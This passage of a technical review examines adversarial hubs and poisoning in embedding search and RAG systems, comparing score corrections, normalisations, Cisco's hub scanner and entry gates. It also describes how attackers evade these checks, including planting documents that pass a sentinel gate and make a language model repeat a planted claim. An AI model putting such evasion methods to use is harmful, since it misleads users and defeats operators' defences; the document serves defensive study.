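The constant β sets the strength of the correction. Bogolin and colleagues found that 20 worked best. At that value, an extra 0.1 of similarity multiplies the exponential by about 7.4. The denominator is large for an item that resembles many bank queries. If the bank queries were used as searches, each item's corrected scores would add up to 1, so an item that matches everything would get only a small score for each query.

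The formula can lower accuracy if the bank doesn't resemble what people search for. In one video search, the right video came first for 14.9% of queries without correction. Correcting with a bank of 5,000 descriptions of film scenes, which retrieved only a small part of the video collection, lowered this to 11.6%. Bogolin and colleagues therefore correct the scores for a new query only if its top result before correction also ranks first for at least one bank query. With this condition, the film bank left accuracy at 14.9%, and a bank of 60,000 captions from the video collection's own training set raised it to 17.3%.

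The method also reduced natural hubness. The skewness of the k-occurrences fell from 0.56 to 0.16 on MS COCO and from 1.21 to 0.39 on the video dataset DiDeMo.

The added condition is less helpful for security. If a hub does not rank first for any query in the bank, the system will not correct the scores when that hub ranks first in a real search.

### A worked example

Suppose the bank has 1,000 queries, β is 20, and someone searches for "a tent beside a lake". The gallery contains the correct picture, a universal hub and a concept-specific hub aimed at searches about camping. The similarities below are invented, but those of the correct picture and the universal hub are close to the averages Zhang and colleagues measured in ImageBind.

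| Item | Similarity to the search | Similarity to the bank queries | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct picture | 0.31 | 0.01 to all 1,000 | 0.40 |
| Universal hub | 0.39 | 0.39 to all 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Camping hub | 0.60 | 0.60 to the only one about camping, 0.20 to the other 999 | 0.75 |

The universal hub drops far below the correct picture because its denominator contains 1,000 large terms. The camping hub stays first because its denominator contains only one large term.

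Whether the correction works depends on the share of the bank's queries that concern the hub's subject. If ten of the 1,000 queries were about camping, the hub's score would fall to 0.10, while the correct picture would score 0.18, even if its similarity to those ten queries were 0.25. A larger bank with the same mix of subjects would not help, because ten times as many queries would make every denominator ten times as large and leave the ranking unchanged.

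### Universal and concept-specific hubs under the correction

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on text searches for images, using MS COCO and ImageBind. They recalculated the bank's statistics after adding each hub, which is the most favourable condition for the defence. The attacker made the hubs without taking the defence into account.

| Hub | Queries | First, before and after correction | Top ten, before and after correction |
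|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | All | 85.1% → 0.0% | 99.0% → 12.2% |
| Word-based | Targeted | 28.6% → 22.9% | 61.7% → 53.6% |
| Word-based | Other | 0.2% → 0.0% | 0.7% → 0.3% |
| Cluster-based | Targeted | 100.0% → 95.3% | 100.0% → 99.0% |
| Cluster-based | Other | 8.6% → 0.1% | 18.4% → 7.6% |

Against universal hubs, the correction raised the share of captions for which the right image came first from 10.9% to 49.7%, slightly above the 48.4% before the attack. But a hub still appeared in the top ten for 12.2% of queries, about 60 times the 0.2% average for an image in a gallery of 5,000.

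Concept-specific hubs lost little effectiveness. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the targeted queries and the typical queries in the bank, as in the camping example. A cluster-based hub targets about one caption in a thousand, so few queries in a general bank resemble those captions.

The cluster-based hubs survived, but probably not because the system failed to list them. The correction clearly affected them, cutting how often they ranked first for other queries from 8.6% to 0.1%. A typical hub kept nearly all its targets but became harder to notice, because it now ranked first for about 25 unrelated captions instead of 2,150.

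### A faster variant

Comparing every item with every bank query takes time. Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, use only the *k* bank queries closest to each item. They average the item's similarity to those queries, multiply the average by a constant α, and subtract the result:

$$s'(q,g)=s(q,g)-\frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{b\in B_k(g)}s(b,g)$$

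*B*ₖ(*g*) is the set of those *k* queries. An ordinary vector index can find them quickly, which made the calculation more than 100 times as fast as an exhaustive comparison. The index can also apply the correction during a search. The system appends the amount to be subtracted to the item's vector and −1 to the query's vector, so the dot product of the two vectors is the corrected score.

The variant works well on natural hubs. With CLIP on MS COCO, it raised the share of captions for which the right image came first from 30.4% to 37.5%, and reduced the number of captions matched to the largest hub from 162 to 48.

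It was weaker against universal adversarial hubs. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the hubs still ranked first for 3.3% of queries and in the top ten for 45.2%, compared with 0% and 12.2% under the full method. A likely reason is that the formula ignores how many bank queries an item matches. An ordinary picture usually has a few bank queries that fit it well, so it also receives a sizeable deduction.

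Suppose α is 0.75, and the closest bank queries have an average similarity of 0.45 to the hub and 0.30 to ordinary pictures. In one search, the hub's score falls from 0.39 to about 0.05, the correct picture's from 0.31 to about 0.09, and a loosely related picture's from 0.25 to about 0.03. The hub now ranks below the correct picture but above the loosely related one, which is often enough to put it in the top ten.

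### The window between updates

Both methods need statistics for every item in the gallery. A service that updates them once a day has none for items added since the last update. A new hub is not yet on Querybank Normalisation's list of items that trigger the correction, so the system does not correct the scores when the hub ranks first. The hub can keep ranking first until the next update, and an attacker could upload a new one after each update.

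The system can update after every upload without recalculating everything, because the formula leaves the denominators of existing items unchanged. It only has to compare the new item with the bank and check whether the item beats the current top result for any bank query. Zhang and colleagues consider updating after every upload too computationally demanding for real systems, partly because a representative bank might need millions or billions of queries. But with a million queries and vectors of 1,000 numbers, the comparison takes about a billion multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in about a second or less. A service could therefore close the window by making an item searchable only after this step, unless its bank is enormous or uploads arrive very fast.

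The bank also goes out of date. An older bank contains few queries about a new film or a breaking news story, so the system would correct the scores of a concept-specific hub aimed at that subject only slightly, even if it had processed the hub immediately.

### Moving the embeddings instead

Other methods change the vectors before the search, so they don't need a bank of queries. Li and colleagues tried three of them against the Black-Hole Attack, in which the attacker plants vectors at the centres of clusters in a database.

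Z-score normalisation treats each vector separately. It subtracts the average of the vector's own numbers from each of them, then divides by their standard deviation:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\operatorname{mean}(x)}{\operatorname{sd}(x)}$$

Fei, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Z-Score Normalization, Hubness, and Few-Shot Learning*, proposed z-score normalization for classifying images from only a few labelled examples. The method gives all vectors the same length and removes their component along the direction in which every coordinate is equal. The average of the collection can still be far from zero in the other directions, which *Hubs and Hyperspheres* (2023) gives as a reason hubs can remain.

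Centring with length normalisation subtracts the average vector of the whole collection from every vector, then scales each result to length one:

$$x'=\frac{x-\bar x}{\|x-\bar x\|}$$

(The word "centring" can be ambiguous. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, it means subtracting the average of a vector's own numbers, which is the first half of z-score normalisation.)

The third method, noHub, comes from *Hubs and Hyperspheres*. It computes a new position for every item on the surface of a sphere, and balances spreading the items evenly, which prevents hubs, with keeping similar items close together.

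The table gives Li and colleagues' results with Contriever vectors. The first figure in each cell is the share of top-ten places taken by planted vectors, and the second is recall. The undefended column shows the results of an attack by someone with a full export of the database.

| Data set | No defence, share only | Z-score | Centring and length | noHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% | 83.1% / 85.8% | 1.7% / 58.7% | 0.7% / 5.5% |
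| MS MARCO | 54.9% | 65.4% / 89.7% | 12.3% / 76.7% | 13.9% / 11.4% |
| Natural Questions | 52.9% | 68.7% / 87.5% | 10.0% / 66.8% | 47.3% / 10.4% |

Recall here appears to be the share of a query's original ten nearest neighbours that the altered search still finds. It appears to have been measured without planted vectors, because real documents can't fill 86% of the places if planted vectors hold 83% of them.

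Z-score normalisation changes the vectors very little, so it keeps most of the original neighbours but also leaves the centres in place. On all three data sets, the planted vectors' share was higher than with no defence. Li and colleagues describe this as a failure to suppress the attack and don't explain the increase.

Centring does much better, although it isn't obvious why subtracting one global average should stop vectors planted at thousands of local centres. A possible explanation is that text embeddings have a large part in common because they are all text. Suppose each vector has a squared length of 1, with 0.65 from this common part, 0.05 from the subject and 0.30 from the individual text. The centre of a cluster keeps the first two parts, while the third averages out. A query on that subject then has a cosine of √0.70 ≈ 0.84 with the centre. If a relevant document shares a third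 of the query's individual part, its cosine with the query is 0.65 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.80, so a vector planted at the centre ranks above it.

Centring removes the common part from both vectors. The query's cosine with the centre falls to √(0.05/0.35) ≈ 0.38, while its cosine with the document is 0.15/0.35 ≈ 0.43, so the document ranks higher. If the subject accounted for much more of the vector, the centre could still rank higher, which may be why centring fails to stop some planted vectors.

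Centring lowers recall because it removes the common part that brought some documents close to many queries. Some of this drop may be an improvement, since a natural hub that leaves a result list counts as a lost neighbour even if it was irrelevant. Recall of 59% therefore doesn't mean that 41% of the useful results disappeared. But centring may also remove some useful results. When Bogolin and colleagues tried an earlier form of centring on video search, the right video came first for 14.4% of queries, compared with 15.0% without it.

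noHub sacrifices far more. Its original purpose was also to classify images from a few examples, where it is enough for images of the same kind to end up near one another. A search engine also needs the right ten documents out of millions, and spreading everything evenly can destroy those fine distinctions. Its apparent success on HotpotQA means little. Planted vectors made up about 1% of the database, so even random results would have given them about 1% of the places.

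Centring is therefore the only one of these methods to offer useful protection with drawbacks some services might accept. Li and colleagues report no test in which the attacker knew about the correction. An attacker who knew could centre a copy of the vectors, compute new cluster centres from that copy, and plant vectors that the correction would move to those centres.

### Defences from image classification

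An attacker who alters an image depends on small, precise changes to its pixels. To protect image classifiers, researchers have tried to destroy these changes by compressing or blurring the image before the network processes it. Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to image search, using JPEG compression, blur, colour and perspective changes, mirroring, and small shifts and rotations.

These transformations also remove details needed for the search. They reduced the rate at which the right image came first by an average of 14.1% across the models tested, whereas Querybank Normalisation slightly improved it.

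An attacker can prepare for the transformations by applying them while computing the perturbation and keeping only changes that still bring the image closer to the average query after blurring or compression. With ImageBind, hubs made this way came first for 24.6% of captions, compared with 85.1% without a defence. The transformations made the attack harder, but 24.6% is still about 6,150 captions, 60 times as many as for the strongest natural hub.

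Adversarial training changes the encoder instead. Developers add altered examples to the training data and teach the network to give them nearly the same embeddings as the originals, so a small perturbation can't move an image as far towards the average query. Certified defences prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result by more than a set amount.

Zhang and colleagues did not test either approach on hubs, but they expect serious difficulties. Most demonstrations of such robustness use small images and small networks, while search engines use detailed photos and very large models. The aim is also harder to define for search than for classification. A classifier can ignore any difference between two pictures of dogs, but a search engine has to distinguish a dog on a beach from a dog on a sofa. An encoder that ignores too many small differences makes search worse,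 but an attacker can exploit the ones it responds to.

Even a perfectly robust encoder would protect only against altered files. The Black-Hole Attack would still work because the attacker stores vectors that no encoder produced.

### Newer methods for reducing hubness

Researchers have continued to improve the correction of natural hubs. *Balance Act* (2023) adds a bank of gallery items to the bank of queries. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) also uses two banks. It points out that the original formula balances only one side of the search, and it balances both with Sinkhorn normalisation, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table of scores until each row and column has the required total. The second bank helps when the system doesn't know the real queries in advance.

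*NeighborRetr* (2025) reduces hubness during training. It distinguishes good hubs, which are relevant to many queries, from bad hubs, which merely lie near the centre. A correction that lowers every popular item's score cannot make this distinction. The training strengthens links to good hubs, weakens links to bad ones and gives anti-hubs a better chance of appearing in results.

The reported tests of these methods use ordinary search benchmarks without an attacker, as do those of TowerBridge, the 2026 method that edits a trained model's weights to narrow the gap between images and text. Good results on natural hubs are weak evidence of security, because the faster variant also handled natural hubs well but left universal adversarial hubs in the top ten for nearly half of the queries.

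Balancing both sides may also fail to stop concept-specific hubs. Like the original formula, it limits an item's total score over all queries. A universal hub's total is spread over thousands of queries, but a concept-specific hub can concentrate nearly all of its total on a few. Balancing also requires a set total for each query, which might reduce the hub's advantage somewhat because the hub would have to compete with other items for a share of that total.

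NeighborRetr evaluates hubs during training, before an attacker adds one. The trained encoder might have fewer empty central regions to target, but an attacker with a copy of it can still compute the average query embedding and alter an image until its embedding is close to that average.

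## Detecting adversarial hubs and screening new items

Rescaling distances and correcting scores are meant to keep a hub out of the results, but they leave it in the collection. An operator can also look for the hub and remove it, or refuse to store it. A hub is useful to an attacker only if it appears in many result lists, so most detectors count those appearances.

### Counting hits from probe queries

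The operator runs a set of probe queries and records how often each stored item comes back. Items that come back far more often than usual may be adversarial hubs.

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* describes an open-source scanner from Cisco that works this way. In Cisco's main tests, the scanner sent 10,000 probes and took the top 20 results for each, which gives an average of 40 hits per item in a gallery of 5,000. A hit counts for more if the item ranks near the top or lies very close to the probe.

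The scanner then measures how unusual each item's hit rate is. An ordinary z-score subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, but hubs inflate both numbers. Cisco uses the median instead, together with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the items' rates from that median. In its usual form, the score is

$$z_i=\frac{h_i-\operatorname{median}(h)}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{MAD}}$$

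where *h*ᵢ is the hit rate of item *i*. The constant makes the score agree with an ordinary z-score when the rates follow a normal distribution.

Suppose a gallery of 1,000 items contains 20 strong hubs with 2,000 hits each, one weaker hub with 200, and 979 ordinary items with about 40 each. The strong hubs raise the mean to 79 and the standard deviation to 274, so the weaker hub has a z-score of only 0.4. The median is still about 40, so if the MAD is 5, the weaker hub has a robust z-score of about 22.

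The formula fails when there are too few probes for the size of the collection. With 10,000 probes and 20 results each, at least 800,000 items in a database of a million get no hits. The median and the MAD are then both zero, so a scanner has to send more probes or set a minimum for the denominator.

### Signals beyond the count

Cisco's scanner adds several other checks to the basic count. One measures how widely an item's hits are spread over different subjects. The scanner groups the probes into *C* clusters, finds the share *p*_c of the item's hits that comes from each cluster, and computes the normalised entropy:

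$$s=-\frac{1}{\log C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_c\log p_c$$

The score is 0 if all the hits come from one cluster and 1 if they are spread evenly across all clusters. In Cisco's tests, universal hubs scored 0.92 and hubs aimed at one subject scored 0.06, so this check helps only against universal hubs.

The stability check adds slight random noise to the probes and repeats the searches for the 200 most suspicious items. An item that keeps its hits gets a higher suspicion score, because a central item should stay close to a query that has moved a little. In Cisco's results, hit counts changed by less than 4% for hubs made by optimisation and by up to 68% for hubs made by averaging documents. The paper concludes that the check catches the averaged hubs, which is confusing because under its own rule their instability would make them look less suspicious.

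To find hubs aimed at one subject, the scanner can count hits separately for each topic and compare an item's hit rate in one topic with its rates in the others. It can also count how often an item is returned for queries from another modality, such as a picture returned for typed text. This count is useful in a mixed collection, but in a gallery that holds only pictures and takes only typed queries, every hit crosses modalities, so it is the same as the ordinary count.

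### How well Cisco's scanner did

The researchers planted ten universal hubs in each of two image galleries, Food-101 and MS COCO, and five in FiQA, a collection of financial texts. Each collection had about 5,000 items. They measured how many hubs were among the highest-scoring items, which an operator would review by hand.

| Collection | Items flagged | Hubs found | Share of flagged items that were hubs |
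|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 and MS COCO, each | 10 (0.2%) | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Food-101 and MS COCO, each | 20 (0.4%) | 10 of 10 | 50% |
| FiQA | 5 (0.1%) | 5 of 5 | 100% |

When the scanner flagged 0.2% of items on Food-101, the count alone found eight of the ten hubs. The count and the spread over subjects together found all ten, while the full scanner found nine. A difference of one hub means little, but these tests provide no evidence that the remaining checks helped against universal hubs.

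The scanner's makers ran these tests themselves and have a commercial interest in the result, since Chang, Habler and Narajala write on Cisco's blog that the research underlies part of the company's AI Defense product. Pathak and Sharma (2026) provide some outside support in *When Global Gating Is Enough*. They ran the scanner on 100,000 documents with hubs of their own, and it found every hub when flagging 0.4% of the items.

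Cisco's test hubs were probably easier to find than many real ones would be. The researchers optimised the vectors directly, without producing a picture or text that the encoder would map to them. They also didn't design the attack to evade the scanner, and the paper lists attackers who try to evade it as an open problem.

Cisco also scanned a million MS MARCO passages, with no planted hubs, to see how many false alarms an operator would face. Flagging 0.1% of them left 1,000 passages to review, all with scores below 10. The planted hubs in the small collections had scored 13 to 17, so Cisco suggests investigating anything above 10. But this threshold separates scores from very different collections, so it may not work within any one of them.

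The count also becomes less reliable as hubs make up more of the collection, because they shift the baseline. Cisco measured how often a randomly chosen hub scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary item. When hubs made up 2% of the collection or less, the hub always or almost always scored higher. At 30%, it did so 96% of the time on Food-101 but only 62% of the time on a collection of computer code. The Black-Hole Attack adds about 1%, which is within the range where the count worked well, but it spreads its vectors over thousands of local centres, and Cisco tested nothing like that.

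### Probes in the wrong place

Li and colleagues tested a simpler filter against the Black-Hole Attack. The filter divides the database into clusters and uses 0.1% of the vectors in each cluster as probes, with at least one per cluster. It then takes the median hit count among vectors with at least one hit and removes every vector with more than twice that many hits.

The table shows the share of top-ten places taken by planted vectors before and after filtering:

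| Data set | Attacker used the stored vectors | Attacker used surrogate queries |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% → 7.1% | 93.4% → 91.9% |
| MS MARCO | 54.9% → 1.5% | 39.0% → 17.4% |
| Natural Questions | 52.9% → 1.6% | 81.5% → 68.1% |

The filter works well when the attacker has computed the centres from the stored documents. It keeps about 95% of the original search results, far more than centring does, and the probes take only seconds with a fast index. When the attacker uses surrogate queries instead, the filter removes almost nothing on HotpotQA.

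The difference arises because the probes are copies of stored documents and therefore find vectors planted among documents. The surrogate attack plants its vectors near users' questions, where few probes land, so the filter records few hits for them even though they fill real users' results.

Cisco's main tests may hide the same weakness. Half of the probes were random stored items, and half were centres of clusters of stored items. The scanner can also use real queries, and operators who log them should include them. That would probably expose vectors planted among the queries, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

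### Filters designed for other kinds of poisoning

Li and colleagues also tried parts of two defences designed to protect RAG systems from false documents about particular questions. Both rely on how an attacker's documents tend to resemble one another.

*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) clusters the whole collection and flags documents that lie too close to a cluster's centre, which is where the Black-Hole Attack puts its vectors. With 10,000 clusters on HotpotQA, this filter flagged 98.3% of the planted vectors when the attacker had used the stored vectors, but only 13.5% when the attacker had used surrogate queries. The centres of query clusters differ from those of document clusters, so the filter checked the wrong locations, much as the probes did.

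The complete SeCon-RAG system would remove no more than that at this stage, because it deletes a document only if a second filter also flags it. In the second filter, a language model extracts the people, things and relations mentioned in the document and compares them with those in a few documents known to be correct. An attacker using the Black-Hole Attack could keep the vector in the database by attaching a coherent text that passes this filter.

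*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the results of each search. It divides the retrieved documents into two clusters and discards a suspiciously tight cluster after checking how many words its documents share. In Li and colleagues' test on HotpotQA, the clustering flagged 73.7% of the vectors planted by the attack with stored vectors and 58.3% of those planted by the surrogate attack.

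Those rates are too low when planted vectors fill most of the list. In the surrogate attack, an average of 9.3 of the ten results were planted. If the filter removes 58.3% of them, about 3.9 remain, alongside at most 0.7 genuine documents. The planted vectors also stay in the database, where later searches can return them.

In TrustRAG's second stage, the language model compares the remaining documents with what it learned in training. This stage can prevent more attacks than the clustering does. In one of Zhou and colleagues' own tests, with a single false document per question, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, 54% with clustering alone and 13% with both stages. Li and colleagues' figures cover only the clustering, so they do not show how often the whole system would repeat a planted claim.

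### Testing an item before it becomes searchable

A periodic scan finds a hub only after users may have seen it. Pathak and Sharma propose to run the count on each new document before the database makes it searchable. Their system keeps 5,571 fixed probes, called sentinels, made up of 5,071 real queries and the centres of 500 document clusters. For each sentinel *q*ⱼ it stores the similarity τⱼ of the tenth-best document, which a new document has to beat to enter that sentinel's top ten. The new document's hub score is the share of sentinels for which it would do so:

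$$h(d)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\big[d\cdot q_j>\tau_j\big]$$

*M* is the number of sentinels, and the bracket counts as 1 when the condition inside it is true and as 0 otherwise.

The system holds a document back for review if its score reaches about 0.0007, which means it appears in the top ten for roughly four sentinels. Pathak and Sharma chose this threshold so that the system would hold back 1% of 5,000 ordinary documents. In their collection of 100,000 documents, the average document appears in the top ten for 0.56 sentinels. The threshold is therefore about seven times the average, close to the factor of five that music researchers use to define a hub.

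The test adds little time if the service computes embeddings itself. Computing an embedding takes 26.4 milliseconds and storing it in the index takes 2.0, while running the test and updating the τ values take 0.9, or about 3% of the total. The test's running time does not grow with the number of stored documents. In a database that receives ready-made vectors, the test and updates would take about 31% of the total time because there is no embedding step.

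A gate that stopped every glossary or overview would be a nuisance, so Pathak and Sharma tested several kinds of legitimate document:

| Documents | Number tested | Share held back |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and overviews | 1,500 | 1.1% |
| Random documents | 2,000 | 1.2% |
| Simple English Wikipedia passages | 1,500 | 0.0% |
| Natural hubs | 1,000 | 86.2% |

Documents on broad subjects are evidently not hubs just because they are general. But the count doesn't distinguish natural hubs from adversarial ones. The natural hubs were the top 1% of the collection by number of appearances, so the gate would stop about 0.86% of all documents for being natural hubs, which accounts for most of its false alarms. Pathak and Sharma suggest deciding such cases by how much the operator trusts the source.

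The gate caught every universal hub the researchers made by optimising a vector directly. When they had to write real text to match the vector, the gate caught an average of 91% of the hubs over five runs, and 79% in the worst run.

*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for services that can't make every new item wait for approval. The service shows an item immediately and hides it if it hasn't passed its checks by a deadline. In a simulation where the checks fell behind, this cut the median number of times poisoned items appeared in results from 34 to 7.

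### Attackers who know about the gate

In the June tests, the attacker knew the gate existed but used different queries from the sentinels. The researchers made hubs for one topic and penalised matches with queries on other topics. A larger penalty λ makes a hub less conspicuous.

| Penalty λ | Queries reached in the target topic | Queries reached overall | Hubs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 21.1% | 100% |
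| 2 | 59% | 6.6% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 1.1% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 7% | 0.0% | 35.5% |

Few hubs got through until they had lost most of their reach. This is encouraging, but the attacker optimised one vector at a time and did not use the sentinels to stay just under the threshold. The study also explicitly excluded attacks that use several quiet documents together.

Two months later, Pathak and Sharma (2026) took up those attacks in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, giving the attacker full knowledge of the gate and its sentinels. The attacker chooses one target query, starts from its vector, and moves slightly away from the average of all queries until the gate would accept a document there. Ten documents placed around that point took an average of 9.96 of the top ten places for the target query. Almost all passed the gate, because each would enter the top ten for very few sentinels. In a test with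 ordinary, fluent text, a language model repeated the attacker's claim for 88% of the targeted queries.

These documents are not hubs, so the attack loses a hub's main advantage, which is that a single universal hub can reach thousands of queries. The attack needs about ten documents for each query it takes over, so the gate still forces a broad attack to use many more documents.

An attacker can also work between these extremes. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) wrote 60 fluent documents per topic without access to the target system. Most covered different kinds of question about the topic. Four covered the ideas the others had in common, so that an index that follows links between documents would be more likely to get from one to the rest. In a collection of two million Wikipedia documents, at least one of the 60 appeared in the top five results for 74% of new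 questions on the topic, and up to 31% of the answers promoted what the attacker wanted. Chen and colleagues report that existing defences against poisoning did not stop the attack. Because the attack is spread over 60 documents, no single one has to match very many queries.

Pathak and Sharma argue that no check at the point of entry can fully solve this problem. Such a check sees only the new documents and the sentinels. If 𝒜 is the distribution of the attacker's batches of documents and ℬ is that of legitimate batches, then for any such check

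$$\text{share of attacks caught}-\text{share of false alarms}\le \mathrm{TV}(\mathcal A,\mathcal B)$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If an attacker can make a batch look just like a legitimate upload on a narrow subject, a check that catches more attacks must also block more legitimate uploads.

The inequality is certain, but how close TV comes to 0 in practice is less certain. A trained classifier separated the attacks perfectly from ordinary documents, including those on niche subjects. It did no better than chance only when distinguishing attacks from artificial uploads, which the researchers made by moving tight groups of real documents to the kind of position an attacker would choose. When the legitimate uploads included these artificial ones, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks at a false-alarm rate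 of 1%. This result is less discouraging if honest uploads rarely occupy such positions, but the paper does not measure how often they do.

A check on actual searches did far better. It flags a query when most of its results are new documents that hardly any other query retrieves, which is almost the reverse of looking for a hub. It caught all the attacks on 300 target queries at the same false-alarm rate. Pathak and Sharma point out that an attacker could evade the check by waiting until the documents are no longer new, targeting a popular query, or sending fake queries to make the documents seem in demand.

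### Do topic-level checks help?

Cisco's paper and Pathak and Sharma's June paper seem to disagree about whether scanning by topic helps detect hubs aimed at one subject. Cisco reports that a scan of the whole collection found none of ten such hubs, while a scan limited to the right topic found all ten. Pathak and Sharma divided their queries into 500 topics, tested each document within each topic, and found no reliable benefit over the single overall score.

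| | Cisco | Pathak and Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Collections | About 5,000 items each in the main tests | 100,000 documents, two collections |
| Encoders | CLIP for images, Qwen3 for text | Five text encoders |
| Other hubs present | 15 harmless universal hubs, added on purpose | The collection's own natural hubs |
| Rule for finding a hub | Among the ten highest scores | Score above a fixed threshold |
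| Targeted hubs found overall | 0% | 100% as vectors, 91% as text |
| Targeted hubs found by topic | 100% | 100% as vectors, 85% as text |

Most of the difference comes from the rule for finding a hub. In Cisco's test, ten of the 15 harmless hubs filled the ten-item review list. The targeted hubs still scored higher than an ordinary item 99.5% of the time, so in a gallery of 5,000, an average of about 25 ordinary items would score above each targeted hub. A review list of about 35 items might have included most of the targeted hubs without any topic scan. Pathak and Sharma's gate uses a fixed threshold, so harmless hubs can't displace the others.

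Cisco's comparison also favours the topic scan, because the researchers knew which topic to scan. An operator would have to scan every topic. Food-101 has 101 topics, so flagging ten items in each could mean reviewing up to 1,010 of its 5,010 items.

Pathak and Sharma attribute their result to the shape of the embedding space. Text embeddings tend to point in similar directions, so a vector that moves towards one topic's queries also moves towards queries in general. A hub that is strong in one topic should therefore be detectable across all queries. Their evidence is broader than Cisco's, with two collections, five encoders and repeated runs. However, much of it comes from tests in which the overall score already caught every hub, so a topic check could not improve on it. When they ran Cisco's scanner on their data, both its overall and topic scans found every hub.

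Both of Pathak and Sharma's checks had trouble detecting targeted hubs when the encoder was E5-large, and the overall score caught only 58% of them. An effective hub could also escape both checks in TREC-COVID, a collection that covers a single disease and has only 50 queries. The topic check did worse there than the overall score because legitimate documents on the same narrow subject also appear in many of the results.

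The papers' findings on text search are therefore consistent. A topic scan can help a reviewer who already suspects a particular subject and can inspect only a few items, but it adds little to a gate with a well-chosen threshold.

Image search may be different, because an overall count of appearances could easily miss word-based hubs. Zhang and colleagues' hubs of this kind reached the top ten for only 0.7% of queries outside their subject, compared with 0.2% for the average image. Neither Cisco nor Pathak and Sharma tested hubs that appear this rarely in an image gallery.

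### What a music catalogue would need

No published study appears to have tested a hub detector or an entry check on a music catalogue. K-occurrences are easier to count in a recommender like Soundpark's than in a search engine, because every query is a song in the catalogue. The recommender already computes every song's nearest-neighbour list, so it can get exact counts without choosing probes.

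A scan for the largest hubs can miss adversarial songs when many natural hubs rank above them. Flagging the top 0.4% of the 15,750 Soundpark songs used in the first attack would select 63 songs. The average promoted song, on 48.5 lists, would not be among them, because 83 unaltered songs were already on more than 75. This was less of a problem in the text and image tests, where the adversarial hubs far outranked the natural ones.

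Counting how many lists each song appears on would be more useful with Mutual Proximity, which left only three natural hubs in the catalogue that Hoedt and colleagues tested. A song on 25 lists would then stand out, and the service could review every song that reaches that threshold. An attacker could stop at 24 lists to avoid review, but would gain less.

If a recommender starts from the average embedding of a listener's songs, its probes should include the vectors of real listeners. The average of many songs usually lies closer to the centre of the data than the songs themselves do, so a service that used only songs as probes could miss a hub aimed at listeners, just as Li and colleagues' filter missed vectors aimed at questions.

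A service that screens new songs would also have to decide what to do with legitimate songs that are naturally hubs. If it received 150,000 songs a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% would hold back 1,500 of them, and a human reviewer could not hear why they were flagged. Lowering such a song's rank by rescaling would be fairer than rejecting it.

The service might be able to tell some adversarial hubs from natural ones by compressing or slightly filtering the uploaded file and recomputing its embedding. A song that became a hub through precisely shaped noise could drop out of many nearest-neighbour lists, while a natural hub should stay in most of them. An attacker who expected this check could look for noise that survives compression, and the check would not catch a new song composed or generated to lie near the centre of the embeddings. A useful trial would plant all three kinds of attack song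 in a real catalogue, use the encoder the service runs, and report how many legitimate songs the check blocks.
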